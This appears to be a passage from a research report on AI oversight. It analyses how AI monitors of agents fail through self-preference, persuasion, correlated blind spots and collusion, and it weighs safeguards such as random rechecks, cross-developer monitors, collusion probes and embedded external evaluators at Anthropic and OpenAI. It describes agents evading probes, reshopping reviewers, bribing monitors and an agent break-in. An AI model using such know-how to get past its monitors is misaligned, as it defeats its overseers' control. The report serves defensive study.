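The test would also need to separate incentives from instructions. Researchers could offer the monitor a benefit for hiding a fault while clearly telling it to report every fault. If larger benefits led to more concealment, the offer would be influencing the monitor despite its instructions. Researchers could then repeat the test with the benefit going to an unrelated model. If the monitor responded just as strongly, it would be hard to argue that self-interest explained the concealment.

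The results would have to hold in work that the model didn't recognise as a test, and with different wording. The principal would also have to carry out its threats and promises, or a model that learned about earlier cases might stop believing them. If a monitor passed all these tests, rewards and penalties could be useful, but the agent it watched might then be able to bribe it.

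## Safeguards that work by arrangement

A developer can also decide which monitor checks which work, what the monitor sees and who rechecks its verdicts. These arrangements don't depend on the monitor wanting or fearing anything, but each prevents only some kinds of monitoring failure.

The most basic arrangement is to assign reviewers without giving the monitored agent a say, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to plants at random. An agent that can start its own reviewers might keep asking until one approves. If each reviewer wrongly approves 10 percent of bad changes and their errors are independent, an agent that can ask up to five reviewers will get a bad change approved 41 percent of the time. Training that rewards approved work could teach an agent to keep asking even if it has no intent to deceive.

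The agent also shouldn't control what the monitor sees. If the monitor reads only the agent's summary, the agent can leave out the fault, so the developer should give the monitor a record taken directly from the tools. The agent shouldn't see the monitor's reasoning either, because that would help it persuade the monitor to approve its work. Assigning monitors doesn't help if every available monitor has the same blind spot or has learned in training to approve everything.

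### Planted faults and random rechecks

Back-checks deterred human auditors from inventing readings. They probably won't deter an AI monitor, but the developer can still use them to find out that it is unreliable. If the developer randomly rechecks 20 percent of the monitor's work, the rate used in Gujarat, the chance of catching none of *n* missed faults is 0.8ⁿ, or about 11 percent for ten faults. On average, the monitor will have missed five faults by the time the developer catches one.

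This assumes that a recheck always finds the fault. Suppose a second copy of the monitor does the rechecking, each copy misses 10 percent of faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. The second copy then finds only 45 percent of the faults the first missed. If a fifth of the work is rechecked, each missed fault has a 0.2 × 0.45, or 9 percent, chance of being found, and there is a 39 percent chance that none of ten missed faults is found. A person or a much more thorough system should therefore do the rechecking, which is feasible for such a small share of the work.

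The developer can also test the monitor by mixing cases with known faults into its ordinary work. These cases are usually fixed examples, which are a reasonable test of a monitor that will read other agents' work. But they make a monitor that will judge its own output look more reliable than it is, because they don't trigger self-attribution bias.

Khullar and colleagues warn that developers may also set the wrong alarm threshold. Suppose that on fixed examples a monitor never rates a bad change above 4 out of 10, so the developer blocks everything rated 4 or lower. If the monitor rates its own bad changes two points higher, some will pass, even though the threshold blocked every bad change in testing.

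A better test has the model attempt tasks whose results a program can verify, then rate its own attempts exactly as it would in real use. Moving the rating to a new conversation is simpler still. Khullar and colleagues note that developers may be tempted to ask for the rating in a follow-up question instead, partly because reusing the model's earlier processing of the conversation saves money.

### Replacing the monitor

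Rotation breaks habits specific to one pair, as rematching did with pricing programs. A monitor could have such a habit if it trained alongside a particular agent or keeps notes about that agent between jobs. Replacing the monitor or deleting its notes might then help. A monitor that starts every transcript without memory has no history with the agent, so rotation helps less.

The replacement also has to be a different model. A new copy of the same model has the same weights, so its verdicts differ from the old copy's only by chance. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models review the same pieces of work several times. Two reviews by the same model shared 52 to 62 percent of their findings on average, compared with 37 to 46 percent for a review by Anthropic's Claude and one by another developer's model.

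Rotating between different models helps most with faults that recur. If an agent leaves the same kind of security hole every week, rotation will eventually bring in a monitor that can recognise it. Unlike a human audit partner, an AI monitor probably wouldn't be more careful if it expected a successor, but the successor could still find old mistakes by rereading its transcripts.

### A second monitor from another developer

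A developer can use two different monitors at once instead of taking turns. If they miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of faults and their misses have correlation *r*, both miss a fault with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Gorbett and colleagues use this general form of the joint-miss formula. *SynthAVE* (2026) gives realistic values for *r*. It used 21 AI judges, some of them versions of the same model, to check labels for online shopping. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. If we apply those values to monitors, and the first monitor misses 20 percent of faults, the formula gives:

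| Second monitor | Faults it misses | Correlation *r* | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same family** | 20% | 0.53 | 12.5% |
| **Other developer, equally good** | 20% | 0.34 | 9.4% |
| **Other developer, weaker** | 31% | 0.34 | 12.5% |
| **Other developer, much weaker** | 40% | 0.34 | 14.7% |

An equally good outsider cuts the share of faults that both monitors miss from 12.5 to 9.4 percent, but this advantage disappears if the outsider misses about 31 percent of faults on its own. The true break-even point may be somewhat higher, because Kim and colleagues found that less accurate models make less correlated errors. Even the weakest monitor in the table catches some faults that the first one misses, but it also adds its own false alarms.

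Song's experiment tested such pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work, made up of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were then planted in each. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. These reviewers all saw only the finished work. The counts imply a correlation of about 0.31 between Claude's misses and GPT-5.4's, close to the figure in *SynthAVE*.

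But much of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Google's lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash was a less useful outside reviewer, finding 24 percent of the errors in an average review, compared with 27 percent for Claude and 40 percent for GPT-5.4.

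The scoring may also have been unfair to Claude. A program matched each finding against error descriptions in Korean, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English.

Claude reviewed code better than the outside models did, but every outside model reviewed the tutorials better than Claude did. The outside models also made mistakes of their own, such as reporting that a tool did not exist, apparently because they had not learned about it. A monitor from another developer might similarly raise an alarm whenever an agent used a legitimate but unfamiliar tool.

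Adding many more monitors helps less than one might expect. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, a standard formula says they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* were worth about 2.6. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the nine-judge panel mentioned earlier, with models from seven families, on whether one sentence followed from another. At that panel's average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent judges would have all been wrong on fewer than one.

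In Kohli's tests, the panel's majority vote was no better than its best member, though in *SynthAVE* the panel beat every individual judge. A developer with money for a third monitor may get better results by spending it on improving the first.

### Limiting what the monitor knows

Reading the work in a new conversation removes most self-attribution bias, but it may not help a model find more errors. Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) had Claude review its own work and scored the reviews on a scale that balances errors found against false alarms. Reviews in a new conversation averaged 28.6 percent. First reviews in the original conversation averaged 27.1 percent, a difference that could be chance, and second reviews there averaged 21.7 percent. The paper's first version reported a clear advantage for new conversations, which disappeared after Song excluded a set of records that could not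 be verified.

A developer can also withhold too much information from the monitor. If the monitor isn't shown the user's request, it can't determine whether the agent had permission to delete a database. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that when models revised their answers on the advice of a judge that lacked the necessary information, they broke more answers than they fixed. Giving the judge that information led to better answers in all three sets of tasks when the judge was one of Anthropic's Haiku models, but not when it was a Gemini model.

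Hiding who wrote the work may help when a monitor defers to other agents. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed the labels showing models in a debate which answers were their own. The models then became less likely to adopt another model's view uncritically and less likely to cling to their own. Uncritical adoption had been far more common, so a monitor may be more likely to give in to an agent than to favour itself.

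A developer could also require a monitor to change its verdict only when the agent supplies new evidence. This would address the persuasion failures described earlier. But a monitor can't be trusted to apply the rule by itself. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined cases where AI judges had ruled for one side although the evidence pointed both ways. When the judges had to list the evidence before ruling, they usually wrote down the evidence against their verdict but ruled that way anyway.

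An ordinary program could enforce part of the rule by rejecting any changed verdict that doesn't cite a file or tool result that wasn't in the first round. The program couldn't judge whether the new item was relevant, but the developer could show both sides' arguments to a fresh copy of the monitor for that. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that models give in more easily to an objection raised in conversation than to the same objection shown alongside their original answer.

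### Redaction and paraphrase

An answer keeps its author's writing style even when the author's name is removed. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether small changes to a text would stop a model from recognising and favouring its own answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave a reason for each answer. Each model then compared its own answer with another model's, in pairs where exactly one was correct. Mahbub and Feng focused on pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong, and found that judges were more likely to choose that answer if they could identify it as their own.

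In the redaction test, a separate model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Human raters found the edited answers just as good as the originals. The judges became slightly worse at recognising their own answers, and when their own answer was wrong, they chose the correct one more often. Kimi K2's accuracy in these cases rose from 29 to 32 percent and Mistral Small's from 27 to 34 percent, so both still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. When Mahbub and Feng also counted the cases where the judge had been right, six of nine judges became more accurate, but DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points.

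The paraphrase test went further by having each judge rewrite the other model's answer in its own words, so that both answers had the same style. Mahbub and Feng expected this to reduce the bias again, but the judges became better at recognising their own answers and favoured them more. Without a difference in style, they apparently chose the answer they agreed with. This is a shared mistake, because the judge accepts the same wrong answer it gave earlier, and rewording the answers cannot remove it.

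Even redaction may correct for a bias that many judges don't have. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to this set-up, the two smaller of three judges rated their own wrong answers lower than other models' wrong answers. Only the largest, Llama 4 Scout, still favoured itself. This fits Mahbub and Feng's finding that harmful self-preference appeared mainly in larger models.

Redaction would also be risky in an agent's transcript, because replacing one word in a command or file name could hide a fault or create one. A developer could instead restyle the agent's commentary and leave its commands unchanged. Mahbub and Feng did get similar results when they restyled computer programs and checked that the output was identical. The judges' accuracy rose or stayed the same against every rival model, though some of these comparisons used few cases.

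### Replaying a case

A human auditor who examines the same accounts twice remembers the first time, but a developer can give a model without memory the same case hundreds of times and change a single detail in some of the runs. If the monitor objects in 90 of 100 runs without the agent's reply but in only 60 of 100 with it, the reply almost certainly caused the drop.

Replays are also needed because a single run can be misleading. In Song's experiments, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors in one run, 37 in the next and 29 in the third, with the same instructions each time. A developer that tested two monitors once each could easily choose the worse one.

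Replaying a case also helps separate random misses from blind spots. If a monitor misses a fault in 30 percent of replays, three readings will all miss it only 2.7 percent of the time. If it misses the fault in every replay, more readings won't help and the developer needs a different monitor. Extra readings also raise more false alarms. A monitor that flags 5 percent of faultless transcripts in a single reading would flag up to 14 percent if any of three independent readings were enough to flag a transcript.

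### Reading internal activity

A developer can also train a probe on the monitor's internal activity. If the probe detects a fault that the monitor's report leaves out, the monitor may have detected it without reporting it. If the probe also misses the fault, a blind spot in the monitor is more likely.

Models' internal activity sometimes contains information that their verdicts leave out. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) compared the two for 50 AI judges on eight benchmarks. On one benchmark, the judges' verdicts were right 62 percent of the time, while a probe of their internal activity was right 91 percent of the time. On another, both were right about 55 percent of the time.

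Using a probe doesn't make a monitor independent, though. Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with written verdicts, adjusting for how readily each accepted claims as true. Two models accepted the same 13.3 percent of false claims in their written verdicts, and the figure fell to 9.1 percent with probes. Almost all of that drop came from the probes' greater accuracy, and their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts.

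Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find shared errors among the claims that both models accepted. It ranked a shared error above a true claim 82 percent of the time on familiar kinds of claim, but 64 to 66 percent of the time on unfamiliar kinds, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

### Probes that look for collusion

Earlier studies reported that probes could distinguish colluding groups of agents from honest ones almost perfectly. But in those tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, November 2026) showed that the probes mostly detected the instruction, not the agent's decision to follow it.

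The study simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a choice for four rounds and then voted. Some committees included agents secretly instructed to push for the option the evidence didn't support. In a second task, a review board decided whether to accept flawed code, which is close to a monitor's job.

Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same secret instruction, along with a note saying they had decided not to go along with it. These agents then refused in private messages to the others. A probe that detects decisions should separate them from the colluders. The table shows how often each probe gave a colluder a higher score than a refuser in the committee task, where guessing would give 50 percent:

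| Probe | Colluder scores higher |
|---|---|
| **Trained as in the earlier work** | 46% |
| **Trained with refusers as innocent examples** | Almost 100% |
| **The same probe, with the instruction removed** | 61% |
| **Trained on agents' free choices, with the instruction removed** | 73% |

The second probe seemed to perform very well until Mohsin and Rahman removed the secret instruction and private messages from the text the model processed. It had mostly been detecting the instruction and the note about refusing. For the last probe, they gave agents identical instructions and let each decide whether to join in, so the instructions couldn't reveal which agents had joined. That probe's better result suggests that a model's internal activity contains some trace of its decision.

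The trace is too weak for a practical alarm. With a threshold that flagged 1 percent of innocent groups, the best version of the free-choice probe caught 45 percent of attempts to collude. If one group in 1,000 were colluding, monitoring 100,000 groups would produce 45 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

Reading the agents' public messages worked even worse. In 57 percent of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. A classifier that knew every agent's public position in every round caught only 5 percent of attempts at the same false-alarm rate. After the vote, flagging any group with a vote for that option identified successful collusion almost perfectly, but by then the decision had been made. Mohsin and Rahman therefore recommend testing collusion detectors before the outcome is known, and on failed attempts as well as successful ones.

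Probes may be more useful when the developer can't see the source of a colluding goal. Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal into some agents' weights, so no instruction mentioned it. The probe trained with refusers scored these agents above honest ones more than 99 percent of the time. But the alarm threshold from the earlier tests flagged 21 to 28 percent of innocent groups, so a developer would have to reset it for each new setting. Agents could also partly evade a probe. When they learned that a probe was monitoring them and the colluders were told to avoid detection, the share of collusion attempts caught fell from 87 to 55 percent.

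All these agents learned to collude from an instruction or from examples of agents that had received one. Mohsin and Rahman also tested their probe on recordings of agents that colluded without being told to, and it did no better than guessing. A simple classifier based on word counts did well on the same recordings because the agents had discussed their plans openly. A monitor that learned in training to let faults pass might have no instruction for a probe to detect and no plan to discuss.

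## The human interests behind an AI monitor

An AI monitor may have no interests of its own, but the people who run it do. The company whose agents the monitor watches is often the one that chooses and trains the monitor's model, writes its instructions, sets the score at which it raises an alarm and pays for the computing. The company's managers have release dates to meet and limited budgets, and they want the published catch rate to look good. Fines, cooling-off periods and fear of a bad reputation have little effect on a monitor, but they affect these managers much as they affect accountants.

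Such interests can influence where the alarm threshold is set. Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 transcripts a day, of which 100 contain a serious fault. At a low threshold, it flags 90 of the faulty transcripts and 2,000 harmless ones. At a higher threshold, it flags 70 faulty ones and 200 harmless ones. Raising the threshold cuts the reviewers' reading from 2,090 transcripts to 270 a day, but the monitor misses 20 more faulty ones. That may be the right decision if tired reviewers would otherwise dismiss correct flags. But a manager who is short of reviewers will probably give the arguments for it a little too much weight.

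A company can also choose which test results to publish. Suppose a monitor's true catch rate for synthetic attacks is 80 percent, and the company tests it on five sets of 50 attacks. On average, the best of the five results will be about 86 percent. If the company published only that result, it would mislead readers about how well the monitor works, even though the figure is accurate for that set.

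Outsiders have found vulnerabilities in these monitors that the developers apparently didn't know about. METR's *Updates* lists two cases from 2026, one in part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and one in OpenAI's. In each case the work took one or two people three weeks, and it was possible only because the developer gave them access.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings,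 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and it supplies their equipment and workspace.

Anthropic chose METR but doesn't pay it. METR relies mainly on donations and refuses any from employees of frontier AI companies. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so losing Anthropic's goodwill would not ruin it the way losing a large client can ruin an audit office. But METR would lose its access to Anthropic's systems, which nobody else can offer.

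Anthropic also gives METR free tokens. METR used them mostly for data analysis in its autumn assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The tokens were presumably for Anthropic's own models, in which case METR was examining the company partly with the company's AI. That probably matters little for adding up figures, but it would matter more if METR relied on those models to find misconduct by their near copies.

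METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it and interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that evidence was missing, but readers can't check whether the missing evidence supports those conclusions.

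Redaction isn't always so heavy. Earlier in the year, METR assessed the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR found that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

METR has also used its access to correct Anthropic's public account. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two but described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Someone who had read only the public version could not have made that criticism. METR had similar access for its earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated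 R&D" section*, when Anthropic showed it five passages redacted from the public version of the February risk report and answered more than two dozen questions.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had never meant to claim that it had audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight.

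METR publicly criticized the August report, which is decent evidence that these friendships haven't silenced it. The criticism is weaker evidence of what would happen if a verdict could stop the release of a valuable model.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise of employee-like access in September. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower.

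Four organisations are taking part. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for METR and Goodfire in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's monitors may have missed, and has provisionally agreed to test the monitors again. Goodfire, which studies models' internal activity, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

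Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but an audit firm whose client had just tried to buy it would have to explain why it could still be considered independent.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for the computing, approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected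 its conclusions. It can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report.

The ban on publishing results from internal-only models is a serious limit, because those models may be the most capable and have the most freedom inside the company. The public could learn that OpenAI's tests work well on released models but hear nothing about any internal agents that later break out of a test environment.

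Apollo's terms bar it from publishing anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

These terms are still better than the ones OpenAI described a year earlier. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company reviewed and approved assessors' publications for accuracy as well as confidentiality. OpenAI also offered to pay every assessor, though some declined, and never made payment depend on the result.

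Developers also want control over what assessors publish and when. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible when a report describes a security hole that attackers could use, but without a fixed limit, a developer could hide a bad result until after a release. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

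Narrow access can also make an accurate report useless. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), researchers at the safety group Nightingale warned that the limits might keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

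### Compared with auditors and bank examiners

The table compares the two arrangements whose terms are clearest with an American company audit and a bank examination.

| | Who chooses the watcher | Who pays | What the watched can hold back | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company auditor** | The audit committee | The company | Nothing in the auditor's published opinion | The company, but it must hire another auditor |
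| **Bank examiner** | The regulator | The regulator, often from compulsory fees on banks | Nothing, by law, from the regulator | The regulator |
| **METR at Anthropic** | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic gives free tokens | Sensitive evidence, but not the conclusions | Anthropic or METR |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | OpenAI | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | It ends after six weeks |

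METR and Transluce are more independent than a company auditor in one respect, because they don't depend on fees from the developer. They have less protection in most other respects. A listed company that dismisses its auditor has to tell investors and hire a new one. If Anthropic ended METR's access, it would break a public promise, and perhaps its pledge under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent evaluators, but it wouldn't have to bring in a replacement.

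Amodei's comparison with banks fits where the evaluators work better than it fits their powers. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and its regulator can order it to stop a dangerous practice. Examiners publish much less than METR does, since most of their findings are confidential, but they report to a regulator that can act on those findings. An American bank can sometimes change regulators by changing its charter, though, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007.

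OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is closer to an audit committee, with independent directors who read the full report and hear complaints. Enron also had an audit committee, which did not prevent the company's accounting fraud.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company depend on employees to tell them where to look. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly about such conversations. The news broke on 1 October, and a week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

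OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not give more specifics.

The researchers deny mishandling information. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

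Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without knowing what the three shared. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the firings show the danger of self-policing, but Koch supports AI whistleblowers and is hardly neutral. Any company needs to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets. Even if OpenAI was entirely in the right, the dismissals could still discourage others from talking to evaluators, because employees who aren't sure what the rules allow will say less. According to the letter, former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

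The rules that OpenAI agreed with Apollo in November are clearer but don't offer much privacy. OpenAI approves a list of employees who may talk to the assessors, though the assessors can ask to speak to more people. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee who has seen a manager ignore a monitor's alarms would therefore have to report it in front of the company. Tips exposed more of the frauds in ACFE's figures than anything else, and many of those informants would probably have kept quiet under such a rule.

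### What the European Commission can inspect

The European Commission can investigate a developer without being invited. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind most agents. It can demand a developer's documents, including safety test results. If those are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model and request technical access, including to source code.

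The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work, and the Act requires them to be independent of every AI developer. A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can see trade secrets but has to protect them.

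These powers may not cover the monitoring most relevant to this report. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and many of the agents that AI monitors watch are used only inside the company that built them. How far the exclusion covers these agents is unsettled.

The Commission also needs people who know what to look for, and there aren't many. METR earns a small part of its income from advising the European AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. METR therefore helps a regulator prepare to examine companies that give METR access and free tokens.

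### Who should choose the evaluator

The best argument for letting developers choose their evaluators is that it has produced access quickly. METR's staff were working at Anthropic in August, before the public promise, while a law forcing Anthropic to admit them might have taken years. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also can't show whether a company's monitors cover all its agents. Companies may also be more open with evaluators they trust.

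Expertise is scarce as well. When OpenAI tested how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if someone retrained it for harm, few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment. OpenAI instead asked outside assessors to review its methods and changed the final procedure after their comments. A regulator that assigned an ordinary accounting firm to this job would have learned very little.

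The counterargument is that each developer can choose the most lenient evaluator. This matters even if evaluators don't care about money. If strict evaluators lose access and lenient ones keep it, the remaining evaluators will be lenient even if none of them ever changed a verdict. Funding evaluators through donations or barring them from holding the developer's shares doesn't prevent this. Gujarat's auditors became far more honest when the plants neither chose nor paid them, and credit ratings rose when borrowers started paying for them.

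Under a similar scheme for AI, developers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would pay evaluators a fixed fee from that fund and assign them to companies. This would provide the stable funding that OpenAI says assessment needs, without making any evaluator depend on one developer. Developers can choose their evaluators today only because they grant access voluntarily. If the law required them to grant it, an assigned evaluator could still work inside the company with full access.

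The scheme would be harder to run than Gujarat's, which had dozens of audit firms. With perhaps five or six capable evaluators, random assignment would keep sending the same people back to the same developers. Some evaluators would have worked for a competitor a few months before, which would make developers even more anxious about trade secrets. The public body could also lose its independence, as the PCAOB may now be doing. Evaluators would need assignments of a year or more to learn a developer's systems, and back-checks would need a second team with equal access.

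As a smaller first step, a government could require developers to send the unredacted reports to a regulator. At OpenAI, Transluce's full findings will go to a committee of the company's parent foundation. A regulator could read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment and keep it confidential, much as bank regulators already do with examiners' reports. It could also ask for the alarm threshold, the date of each change to it and the name of the manager who approved each change.
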